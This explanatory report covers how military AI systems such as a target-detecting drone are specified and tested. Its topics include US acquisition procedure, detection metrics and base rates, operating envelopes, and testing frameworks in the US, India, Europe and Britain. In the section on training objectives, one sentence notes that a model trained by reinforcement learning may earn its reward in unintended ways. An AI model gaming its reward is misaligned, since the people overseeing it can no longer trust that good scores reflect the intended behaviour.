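# Testing Defence AI Systems Against Their Specifications, and Revising the Specifications

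## What a military specification is and how systems are tested against it

Armed forces buy most of their equipment against a specification, a written statement of what a system must do, how well, and under what conditions. A company builds the system, testers check it against the specification, and officials then decide whether troops should have it. AI makes this process harder because a learned model's behaviour comes from data, not from rules an engineer wrote, and testers cannot try every situation the model will meet. An older problem, which is not limited to AI, is that a system can satisfy every line of its specification and still be no use to the people who asked for it.

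The US Department of Defense's standard, *Defense and Program-Unique Specifications Format and Content* (2003), defines a specification as a description of essential technical requirements together with the criteria for deciding whether a product meets them. (Documents since September 2025 also call the department the Department of War.) A requirement is one testable statement within the specification. The standard bans words like "adequate" and "best possible". No test can determine whether a radio is adequate, for example. It also calls for test methods that other people can repeat, and for wording loose enough that several companies can bid.

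Specification writers are supposed to produce a performance specification where they can, which states the results the buyer wants and leaves the method to the company. So a performance specification for a system that finds vehicles need not mention AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats whether to use AI, and what kind of model, as choices for the design engineers.

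### From a need to a contract

Suppose a brigade keeps failing to spot enemy trucks moving up to the front, and its commander wants a drone that finds them. (The drone and its numbers are invented, but the procedure is American.) Until a reform in 2025, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018) set the route from such a complaint to a formal requirement. The armed service behind the idea first described the capability gap in an Initial Capabilities Document, then set out the performance it wanted in a Capability Development Document. If the need affected more than one service, a council of senior officers reviewed whether the proposed capability would fill the gap.

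The performance document sets numerical requirements, usually as two values, a threshold and an objective. The threshold is the lowest acceptable value, which the handbook text *Define Requirements* bases on the user's judgment of what the mission needs. The objective is the better value that the user would like. According to a Department of Defense glossary, gains beyond it are not worth the money. The two values may be the same when a modest improvement would make no difference in the field. For the drone, the requirement might read, "The system shall detect at least 90 per cent (threshold) or 95 per cent (objective) of trucks on open ground, by day, from a height of 1,500 metres, with no more than one false alarm per flight hour."

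A numerical requirement needs a reason. *Requirements Rationale*, guidance from the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives two model examples. An attack aircraft must hold a video link with drones at 50 kilometres (threshold) or 100 (objective), and a heavy-lift helicopter must have a mission reliability of 89 per cent (threshold) or 90 (objective). The helicopter figures make sense once the reader knows the task, which is for a unit of 28 aircraft to carry 73 loads 110 nautical miles from ship to shore in a single night. Testers who know the task can judge how a shortfall would affect the mission. The guidance also acknowledges that the headline parameters have sometimes not been enough to judge whether a system can do its mission.

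The service's programme office then turns the approved document into a contract specification, which engineers break down into requirements for each part. The drone's 90 per cent requirement becomes a resolution for the camera, a detection rate for the model and a maximum delay for the radio link. Systems engineers draw the process as a letter V. The left arm runs down from how troops will use the system, through its overall requirements, to the detailed design. The right arm runs up through the tests, from the devices to the subsystems to the whole system.

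### Meeting the specification and doing the job

Testers do verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking that it serves its intended use, whatever the specification says.

In the drone example, testers park 200 trucks on an open range and fly the drone over them at 1,500 metres on a clear day. It finds 186, or 93 per cent, and stays within its limit for false alarms, so it passes verification (leaving aside how many trials such a figure needs). Soldiers from the brigade then take it on exercise against an opposing unit, whose drivers stop under trees when they hear it. This time it finds 30 trucks out of 100. The drone has failed validation although nobody has broken the contract, because whoever wrote "on open ground" into the specification expected an enemy that would stay in the open.

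The United States uses a different kind of test for each of these two checks. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study by a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks whether it meets its operational intent. Developmental testing therefore corresponds to verification and operational testing to validation. US law defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic operational conditions", with typical military users, to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for combat.

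Developmental and operational testing overlap in practice. Operational testers also measure a system against its key parameters, and developmental testers sometimes notice that a requirement makes no sense. But the distinction still helps a reader see which question a test result answers, which reports of successful tests often leave out.

### Who tests and who decides

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the testing is divided. Contractors and government testers share developmental tests. Only government testers run operational tests, through an agency in each service. They also run live-fire tests, which examine how well a system set up for combat survives attack or destroys its targets. At the Pentagon, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing.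 DOT&E oversees operational testing and must approve the operational test plans of every major programme.

A master plan covers all the stages and sets out the thresholds and objectives, the criteria for judging them and the decision points. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's traditional sequence. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both is cleared for fielding. The service later declares an initial operating capability, meaning that an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. Full capability can take several more years.

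For the largest programmes, a senior acquisition official, rather than the testers, decides whether to proceed at each of three formal gates, with the test results as evidence. The Defense Science Board describes the gates: Milestone A opens the work of maturing the technology, Milestone B formally establishes the programme and begins full engineering development, and Milestone C moves it to production. In the main operational test, the people who will operate the system use production models or close copies of them. This test normally comes before production reaches its full rate, when a good deal of money has already been spent and a bad result is unwelcome.

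This is why people disagree about how independent testing should be. *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, defends the legal separation of developmental and operational testing, arguing that contractors and other advocates of a programme often heavily influence developmental testing. The Defense Science Board is more concerned about delay. When the company, the developmental testers and the operational testers run separate trials in turn, knowledge is lost at every hand-off, so the board would prefer single test events that serve all three. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because testers can share a flight and its data but judge the results separately, provided the independent office has enough staff to do so.

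GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that large staff cuts in 2025 at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, had left the remaining employees with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track acquisition route.

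### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

An engineer who writes a vehicle detector by hand might tell the program to flag any object longer than four metres and warmer than the ground around it. A tester can read that line, see where the behaviour changes, and try objects 3.9 and 4.1 metres long. The 2025 guidebook calls such programs "procedural AI" and treats them as ordinary software for testing purposes. They can be large and full of faults, but testers know how to test them.

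A learned model has no such line. Developers show it many images in which people have marked the trucks, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever it gives a wrong answer. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and in general no single one represents length, warmth or anything else a tester could check. Inspecting the training data and procedure doesn't help much either. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models.

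The more awkward difference is that performance falls off less predictably in most learned models than in physical systems. Inside a physical system's performance envelope, behaviour mostly changes smoothly. If an aircraft handles well at 5,000 metres and at 6,000, it will very probably handle well at 5,500. Engineers also know where to expect exceptions. For example, physics predicts that handling can change abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound. The guidebook points out that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. Performance can drop anywhere inside the envelope, not only at its edge.

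The guidebook gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It comments little on them, so the drone example is used here to show what each one means in practice.

1. Model outputs are unpredictable in practice. Testers cannot work out beforehand which truck the drone will miss; they have to fly and see.
2. Models are sensitive to small changes in input. A little glare on a windscreen may turn a truck into a shed. And since nobody can recreate the same glare to the last pixel, testers may be unable to reproduce the failure.
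3. Some models are complex and opaque. After a miss, an engineer has no faulty line of code to point to.
4. The parameter spaces have a great many dimensions. The guidebook uses "parameter" both for a model's internal numbers and for the conditions it works in, and the conditions alone are enough to defeat a tester. Seven of them (height, camera angle, sun, haze, terrain, type of truck, camouflage) with ten settings each make ten million combinations. At one a minute, day and night, that is 19 years of flying.
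5. Outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. If nearly every truck in the training images stood on a road, the model may have learned something about roads. New images that cure one fault may bring on another.

Testers of an ordinary aircraft couldn't test ten million combinations either. They can test a few hundred points because they can trust the aircraft to behave smoothly between them. Without that smoothness, the same few hundred points support a much weaker claim. The guidebook's list matters mainly because it shows that testers can generalise much less from the tests they ran. Developers also change AI systems often, so a result may describe a version that is no longer in use. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately, and search deliberately for the worst cases.

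AI can still be tested. The Defense Science Board judged today's test processes generally adequate for software that recognises major items of combat equipment, a case similar to the drone. The targets and sensors change slowly, training images exist, and success is easy to measure, for example by the share of targets identified and the rate of false alarms. The Board was far less confident in these processes for systems that have to change within days or hours to keep up with an opponent, as jammers of roadside bombs did, or in real time, as in electronic warfare.

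The board's confidence and the guidebook's pessimism are compatible because they concern different claims. Testers can establish that a drone has a good average detection rate, but not that there are no conditions in which it detects poorly. The National Academies say it is certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. The 2024 manual's procedures are meant to catch some of this behaviour beforehand, using independent test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike those in training. The procedures do not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

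A detection rate is also of limited use because technical measures may not track how a system performs in operations. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions about this and recommends that testers revise their measures as they learn. Specifications also become outdated. The Defense Science Board notes that years can pass between setting requirements and the final operational tests, while opponents keep changing. By the time a drone that meets its original requirement is delivered, opponents may have learned to hide the trucks it was meant to find. GAO put the expected wait for a first usable capability at about 12 years, on average, across 79 major programmes.

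How should testers measure an AI system against its specification when they can try only a small fraction of the situations it will face? If the specification itself is wrong, who should change it and when, and how much say should the company that builds the system have?

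## Writing a requirement for an AI system that can be tested

The drone requirement in the previous section is to find 90 per cent of trucks, but the brigade wanted the enemy's trucks, and roads near a front also carry farmers, aid convoys and fleeing families. A drone that raised an alert for every truck in sight would find all the trucks, and none of its alerts would count as false. To turn "find enemy vehicles" into a requirement that can be tested, the writer has to specify the task, the measure, the threshold and the operating envelope, which is the range of missions, places, conditions and opponents for which the company claims the performance. The writer also needs reference data to test on and a test oracle, a way of deciding whether the drone's answer was right.

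According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, AI should not be a requirement at all. A requirement for "an AI-powered detector" would exclude a radar that detected trucks better, and a system could meet the requirement without detecting any trucks.

The writer defines the task first, because "find" is ambiguous. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, separates detection, which locates possible targets in a scene, from classification, which assigns each one to a category. The brigade needs both, so its task might read, "For each vehicle that crosses the camera's view, decide whether it is military, and alert the operator if it is." This differs slightly from the commander's request, because a camera can recognise a military truck but often can't tell whose it is. The writer has to handle that elsewhere, for example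 by limiting the drone to areas without friendly units.

### Choosing the measure

Suppose the drone watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It flags 90 of the military vehicles and 99 (1 per cent) of the 9,900 civilian ones. Testers set out such results in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
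| Civilian | 99 (false positives, FP) | 9,801 (true negatives, TN) | 9,900 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these numbers:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all vehicles = 9,891 / 10,000 = 98.9 per cent
- Recall, or probability of detection = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 99 / 9,900 = 1 per cent
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 189 = 47.6 per cent

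More than half of the alerts are for civilian vehicles, although the recall and the false-positive rate both look reasonable. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so the 1 per cent of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged outnumber the 90 per cent of military vehicles correctly detected. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, slightly better than the drone. The guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack and is almost perfectly accurate.

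If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector has a precision of 99 per cent when half of the vehicles are military, 91 per cent when a tenth are, and 8 per cent when one in a thousand is. A company that tested it on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles could truthfully report 99 per cent, but most of the drone's alerts would be wrong if the brigade used it where one vehicle in a thousand is military.

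Precision is the measure soldiers notice, but it is a poor contract requirement unless the contract also states the mix of vehicles. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change merely because civilian traffic gets heavier, so the writer can start from the precision the brigade needs and work back to a false-positive rate. If one vehicle in a hundred is military, 90 per cent precision allows the drone to flag only 10 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example.

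A "false-alarm rate" needs a denominator too. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, describes one version that divides the area of false detections by the area of the image and another that counts false detections per frame. The earlier drone requirement allowed one per flight hour. If 500 vehicles pass in an hour, a 1 per cent false-positive rate gives about five false alarms, which exceeds that limit, though the same drone would meet it on an empty road. The survey also notes that probability of detection is the field's main operational measure even though it ignores false positives.

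The company also has to measure recall and false positives at the same detector setting. Most detectors give each vehicle a score, and engineers choose the cut-off above which the system raises an alert. A lower cut-off catches more military vehicles but also flags more civilian ones. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Unless the requirement fixes a single cut-off, the company can quote its recall from one point on the curve and its false-positive rate from another.

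Combining precision and recall in one score hides the trade-off between them. The popular F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.62 for the drone. A detector with the two figures swapped, which found only 48 per cent of the military vehicles but was right in 90 per cent of its alerts, would have the same score. Most commanders would prefer one detector to the other. According to the guidebook, testers should ask users how much each kind of error matters.

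### Deriving the threshold

Section 1 based the threshold on the user's judgment, but sometimes an engineer can calculate one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does so for an aircraft warning system whose camera looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The paper starts with a safety target for the whole system and derives the recall the model needs.

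1. A safety assessment classes a failure of the alert as minor, because the pilot is also watching for signs. The target for failures of that class is at most one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Engineers divide that allowance among the components, using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to its possible causes. The sign detector may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
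3. The taxiing speed, braking distance and pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images of each sign. The system confirms a sign if the model spots it in at least 6 of them, so a failure takes 7 or more misses.
4. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability *m*, independently of the other images, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *m*^*i* (1 − *m*)^(12 − *i*) for *i* from 7 to 12. C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when *m* is about 0.124.
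5. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. The requirement becomes a recall of at least 0.9 per image.

Anyone who doubts the 0.9 can trace the derivation and check its assumptions. The most obvious one to question is independence. Pai defends it, but fog or a low sun could spoil all 12 images at once, which would make the real risk of failure much higher than the formula gives. The derivation also assumes that nothing in the scene could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, so it sets no limit on false alarms, which are the larger problem for the truck detector.

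A requirement for "90 per cent detection" also has to specify whether it means 90 per cent of trucks or 90 per cent of images. Under the same six-out-of-twelve rule, and again assuming independence, a drone could find 90 per cent of trucks with a model that recognised a truck in only 64 per cent of images.

### Defining the operating envelope

Defining the envelope requires listing the conditions and how often each one occurs, because both affect the test result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A test on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 per cent, while a test on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86 per cent. Both figures are correct for their samples, but a German customer should expect 90.7 per cent, because Germany has about four cats for every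 three dogs.

The same thing happens with the drone. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of military trucks in the open and 50 per cent of those under trees. If nine trucks in ten are in the open, its recall is 90.5 per cent and it passes. If half are under trees, its recall is 72.5 per cent.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the envelope into classes of situation and giving each class a probability. The writer subdivides the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Testers then draw cases at random according to those probabilities. The resulting statistical model can also serve as the requirements document, since it records the situations the customer thinks the system will encounter. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can complete the subdivision for a realistic environment. In earlier experiments, however, he reports that even a rough statistical model did much better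 than choosing combinations of conditions without regard to their frequency.

His worked example is a train, and railways have timetables and weather records, whereas military planners have much less to go on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests adapting the driving industry's declared operating domains to command systems, but acknowledges that a contested environment is harder to specify in advance than weather, road types and speeds. For the truck detector, the enemy decides what share of its trucks will be under trees, and may change that share after losing some of them.

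Another difficulty is that many military missions depend on rare events. The guidebook warns that for these, data that mirror the usual conditions may even be counterproductive. If one truck in a hundred carries a missile launcher, a representative test provides almost no evidence of how well the system handles missile launchers. A sensible requirement would therefore set both an average level of performance over an agreed mix of conditions and a minimum for each condition that matters. The minimum protects the brigade when the forecast of the mix is wrong. These conditions could include the difficulties that *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* names for radar: a target's pose, moving parts, partial concealment, noise and jamming.

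### Reference data and the test oracle

Reference data are the images or trials on which testers measure the system, with the right answers attached. The guidebook distinguishes verification of these data from validation. Verification means checking that the data are correct, well formatted, recent and plentiful enough, and free of tampering. Validation means checking that they suit the mission, for instance that the labels include every category that matters and that situations occur together as they would in the field. Perfectly labelled photographs of parked trucks in summer would pass verification but fail validation for a winter campaign.

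The oracle supplies the right answers. These are easy to establish on a test range, because testers put the trucks there and can fit them with position recorders. With footage from real operations, people have to label the images, and they need rules for deciding whether to count, for example, a truck with only its bonnet showing or a civilian lorry that soldiers have painted green.

When targets are rare, small labelling errors can badly distort test results. If labellers wrongly mark 1 per cent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles as military, the reference data will contain 99 false military vehicles alongside the 100 real ones. A perfect detector would then score a recall of about 50 per cent. The oracle therefore has to be considerably more accurate than the system it is used to test, which is difficult to achieve when the best one available is an analyst who is tired and working from the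 same image as the system.

With invented figures, the finished requirement might look like this.

| Part | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Task | For each vehicle that crosses the camera's view, decide whether it is military; alert the operator if it is |
| Measure | Recall and false-positive rate per vehicle, at one fixed cut-off |
| Threshold (objective) | Recall 90 (95) per cent on average and 75 (85) per cent in every listed condition; false-positive rate 0.1 (0.05) per cent |
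| Operating envelope | Daylight; 1,500 metres; agreed shares of open ground, woodland edge, haze and camouflage nets; no friendly vehicles in the area |
| Reference data | Range trials and operational footage that the company has not seen |
| Test oracle | Position recorders on the range; for footage, two labellers working apart, with a third to settle disagreements |

Every entry adds to the cost of testing. The guidebook says that testers traditionally made sure a requirement was testable, and that with AI they must also check that the test is affordable. Checking a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent takes thousands of civilian vehicles, even before allowing for the number of trials needed to make the result statistically convincing. If there isn't enough money for the tests, the programme office would do better to narrow the envelope before signing the contract than to keep a broad claim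 that nobody will test.

### "As good as a human"

Users who dislike percentages often ask for a system that "detects targets as well as humans". According to the guidebook, this is ambiguous because it could refer to average or peak performance, to the average or the best human, or to how rarely each does badly. Human performance varies a great deal on the tasks that armed forces tend to give to AI, and the machine's performance varies in a different way because it is sensitive to small changes.

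In a hypothetical trial, ten analysts and the drone view the same footage. The analysts find 85 per cent of the military vehicles on average, the best analyst finds 94 per cent, and the drone finds 90 per cent. On the haziest tenth of the footage, the analysts' average falls to 60 per cent and the drone's rate falls to 40 per cent. The drone is therefore better than the average analyst overall but worse than the best one, and it is worse than the average in the conditions where the brigade may need it most. A comparative requirement becomes testable once it specifies the people, their training and hours, the footage and the measure, which makes it a numerical requirement with a threshold taken from a human trial.

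A comparison with current practice can still be useful when nobody knows what level of performance to require. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply computer vision to drone video, had no formal performance requirements for its models. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the team searched the requirements databases for existing needs that a commercial algorithm might meet, then set testable measures for it. Users accepted a model mainly when they and the team agreed that it performed adequately in operational conditions compared with existing non-AI methods.

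This made Maven quicker than a traditional programme, but whether a model is agreed to be adequate depends on who takes part in the decision. The National Academies acknowledge that the approach can produce specifications that are too broad and contracts that differ from what users need, and they recommend constant discussion between developers, users and testers. They also warn that a narrow requirement may lead officials to reject an AI system that did better than expected in other respects. The guidebook would allow a gain elsewhere to offset a shortfall against one threshold, provided that the mission still succeeds.

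### Human judgment and ethical principles

Some requirements come from policy, such as the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The guidebook calls for restating this as a testable hypothesis, but "appropriate" is the same kind of word as "adequate", which the department's specification standard bans.

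Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for carrying the phrase over from its 2012 predecessor without making it clearer. Others prefer "meaningful" or "effective" human control, as Just Security notes, but neither adjective is easier to measure. The phrase may also become law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

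There is a reason for the vagueness. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to act, while a crew watching a parked truck may have an hour, so no single number would suit both. A requirement for one system in one role can be more exact. Suppose the army arms the drone, so that it proposes targets and an operator approves or refuses each strike. One possible conversion is:

"Trained operators, tested at the end of a normal shift with alerts arriving at the rate expected in combat, shall refuse at least 95 per cent of alerts on civilian vehicles and approve at least 90 per cent of alerts on military vehicles. When an operator cancels a strike, the system shall stop it within two seconds in 99 per cent of trials."

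Testers can run this test, and an operator who approves everything or refuses everything will fail it. The end of the shift matters because, as the guidebook notes, human monitoring has to work under fatigue and boredom as well as heavy workload. In the earlier example of 189 alerts, operators who just met the minimum figures would approve strikes on 81 military vehicles and about 5 civilian ones. Testers can establish whether operators reach that standard, but whether 5 civilian vehicles in 86 strikes is "appropriate" is for commanders and lawyers to decide, which the old wording let everyone avoid. The testable wording also leaves out part of what judgment means, since an operator who approved a strike on a military ambulance would count as correct because it is a military vehicle.

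Some of the department's AI ethical principles are easier to turn into testable requirements than others. The directive lists five: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, and testers can time how long that takes. "Traceable" requires staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, some of which an exam could test. In 2023 the directive required two Pentagon offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. Two years later the guidebook, which omits "equitable", still found that measures for the other four were not well established.

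The principles have since changed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", and redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" capabilities used securely and within the law, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion in procurement, and ordered them to bring existing AI guidance into line. A requirement that merely cites a principle changes meaning when the principle does. "Equitable" had meant taking steps to minimise unintended bias. For the drone, a writer could have turned that into a maximum false-positive rate for each common type of civilian lorry, which the brigade would want under either policy.

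### Training data and rewards as part of the specification

When engineers choose a learned model, part of the specification moves into the training data, which contract officers seldom examine. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a trained model as a "learned specification derived from data", which can behave wrongly even when the code is correct. The contract may say "military vehicle", but the model learns what that means from the labels. If the labellers marked every green lorry as a military vehicle, the model will learn to do the same.

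The training objective, the quantity that the training procedure tries to minimise or maximise, matters in the same way. Suppose it counts errors. The drone in the example makes 109, 10 misses and 99 false alarms, while a useless detector that never raises an alert scores better with 100, all misses. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the drone scores better, with a total of 199 against 1,000. The factor of ten expresses military priorities, but a programmer may have picked it without asking anyone. In reinforcement learning the reward function does the same job, and a model may find ways of earning the reward that nobody intended. The guidebook says testers should know exactly what the training optimised and check it against what users value.

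Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how to establish and write down what a system must do, have begun to write requirements for data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, proposes making each data requirement, such as its source, freshness or quality, a testable obligation. For systems built on language models, it describes developers writing the requirement directly as a reference dataset with scoring rules and thresholds, and rerunning this test throughout the system's life. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Hassine, 2025) offers a model of goals for comparing candidate datasets.

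Turning "find military trucks in haze" into a list of the images needed for training is still mostly guesswork. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) finds that this is difficult with current techniques, and proposes that experts first draw a diagram of causes and effects. For the drone, haze lowers contrast and contrast affects detection, so the data should cover the range of contrasts. The paper's own example is a fault detector for the cooling of electric motors, which is very different from a battlefield system. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* cites a mapping of the field by Villamizar and colleagues, which found that methods designed for machine learning had undergone little evaluation.

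Specifying data is also in tension with the rule that a buyer should state results and leave the method to the company. A government that dictates the training images takes over part of the design, and some of the blame if the system fails. One workable division is for the buyer to write the labelling rules and state how serious each type of error is relative to the others, since these reflect what the users want, and for the company to decide which images to collect and how to train on them. The contract still has to give testers access to enough of the company's data to check that it followed the rules.

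## Common evaluation criteria in the United States, India, Europe and Britain

The drone's requirement took six decisions, from the wording of the task to the choice of test oracle, and those decisions suit only that drone. In February 2026 the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). If testers started from nothing in every programme, some would forget to test in haze or with tired operators, and officials would struggle to compare systems. Defence ministries and agencies have therefore begun to issue common criteria, which name the properties that testers should assess in every AI system. These criteria are more specific than a principle such as "reliable" but more general than the figures in a single specification.

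More specific criteria save more work. The heading "robustness" prompts the writer of the drone's specification to consider haze. A test procedure would also cover how to add the haze and what to compare, and a numerical threshold would set the largest acceptable fall in recall.

### Four American frameworks for planning tests

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four frameworks for planning tests of AI. The topics below come from its announcement (CDAO, 2024), and the drone example shows what they might mean in practice.

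- Model testing examines the data and algorithms on their own, including the integrity of the data, bias, resilience and drift (a change in performance over time). For the drone, testers would measure recall and false positives on images the company had never seen.
- Systems integration testing examines whether the model works reliably and securely inside the larger system. A correct detection is useless if the radio link delivers it after the truck has gone.
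- Human-systems integration testing covers the users' trust, their mental workload and how well they can follow what the system is doing. More than half of the drone's alerts were for civilian vehicles in the earlier example, so testers would want to know how soon operators start ignoring them.
- Operational testing examines effectiveness, suitability and survivability in the field. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from that February, specifies representative missions against "realistic adversaries", who in this case are drivers hiding under trees.

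Testing at each level helps to locate a fault. Suppose the brigade misses half the trucks on exercise, but the drone's log shows that the model detected nearly all of them. The fault is then in the radio link or with the operators, so retraining the model would waste money.

The frameworks are guidance, and CDAO subtitles the one on models "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy". A programme that follows it produces a test strategy and test results, but has to find its own thresholds. CDAO also supplies software for testing models through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme.

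CDAO presented the frameworks as a first step, with guidebooks to follow. The February briefing aimed more ambitiously to turn best practice into policy, which would give testers more leverage in negotiations. An impatient programme manager is more likely to grant a tester another month of trials if a rule requires it. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing includes a section on the four frameworks but, like them, it is guidance rather than policy.

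### Voluntary criteria in India and Europe

India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024. The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) describes it as a set of structured criteria for judging trustworthiness throughout development. Gowri also finds that India has no explicit, enforceable rules for defence AI. Organisations rely on their own internal practices and face no legal penalty for ignoring the criteria.

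The Ministry of Defence's Directorate of Standardisation, which standardises the armed forces' requirements, could give the principles more force. It adopts standards from the Bureau of Indian Standards so that a product can serve both civilian and military buyers. The bureau takes part in the international committee on AI standards, so an international robustness test could reach Indian military specifications if the bureau and then the directorate adopted it. Gowri describes no such route for the ETAI principles. At present a programme office could cite them in the drone's contract, but it would have to write its own tests to check whether the company had met them.

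The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so European ministries have no shared law to apply. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from the European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, is not binding. The paper offers "food for thought", which ministries may use as a reference for future research. Ten of the 16 named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries.

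Much of the white paper concerns how to build and buy AI systems. It replaces the V-shaped development cycle used in engineering with a W-shaped one, in which the AI model goes through one set of processes on the development computer and another on the hardware that will run it. The second set matters for a drone because engineers often have to shrink a model to fit a small processor, and the smaller version may miss trucks that the original detected. An annex, the European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks*, sets out a ten-step process for establishing that a system is trustworthy. It warns that developers currently build and test models in isolation from the real environment.

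The white paper's recommendations include a shared repository of defence AI risks, a plan for managing AI standards, new test facilities and a standard method of evaluating general-purpose AI. Until ministries act on these, European companies can choose to follow a process, but there is no common European test that their products must pass.

### Binding rules in Britain

Britain has made its criteria compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. It covers both targeting software and language models for personnel work, but not predictive text on phones or low-risk office tools.

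Compliance requires a good deal of evidence. For the drone, the team must:

- define the operating context, and the performance targets within it;
- demonstrate those targets with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure;
- keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification;
- analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including faults in the data;
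- assess the ethical risks at the outset, and again after any change that alters them.

JSP 936 also covers the part of a specification that is contained in the training data. In ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it. In machine learning, they often cannot trace a requirement that far. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires teams to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. For a truck detector, a team would have to justify the labels on its training images and how heavily training penalised a missed truck.

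The system's risk rating determines who approves it. The armed services and the ministry's other main organisations can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. Major and severe risks go to bodies that oversee the whole of defence, and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The drone would get special attention if it were armed, because the ministry singles out AI used in "kinetic effects". Each organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the ministry an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

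A weakness of this arrangement is that teams rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose the armed drone could strike civilian lorries, and the safeguard is an operator who refuses bad targets. A team that trusts its operators may rate the risk as moderate and so avoid a senior review. But only testing can establish whether tired operators refuse bad targets, and the team makes its first assessment before any tests.

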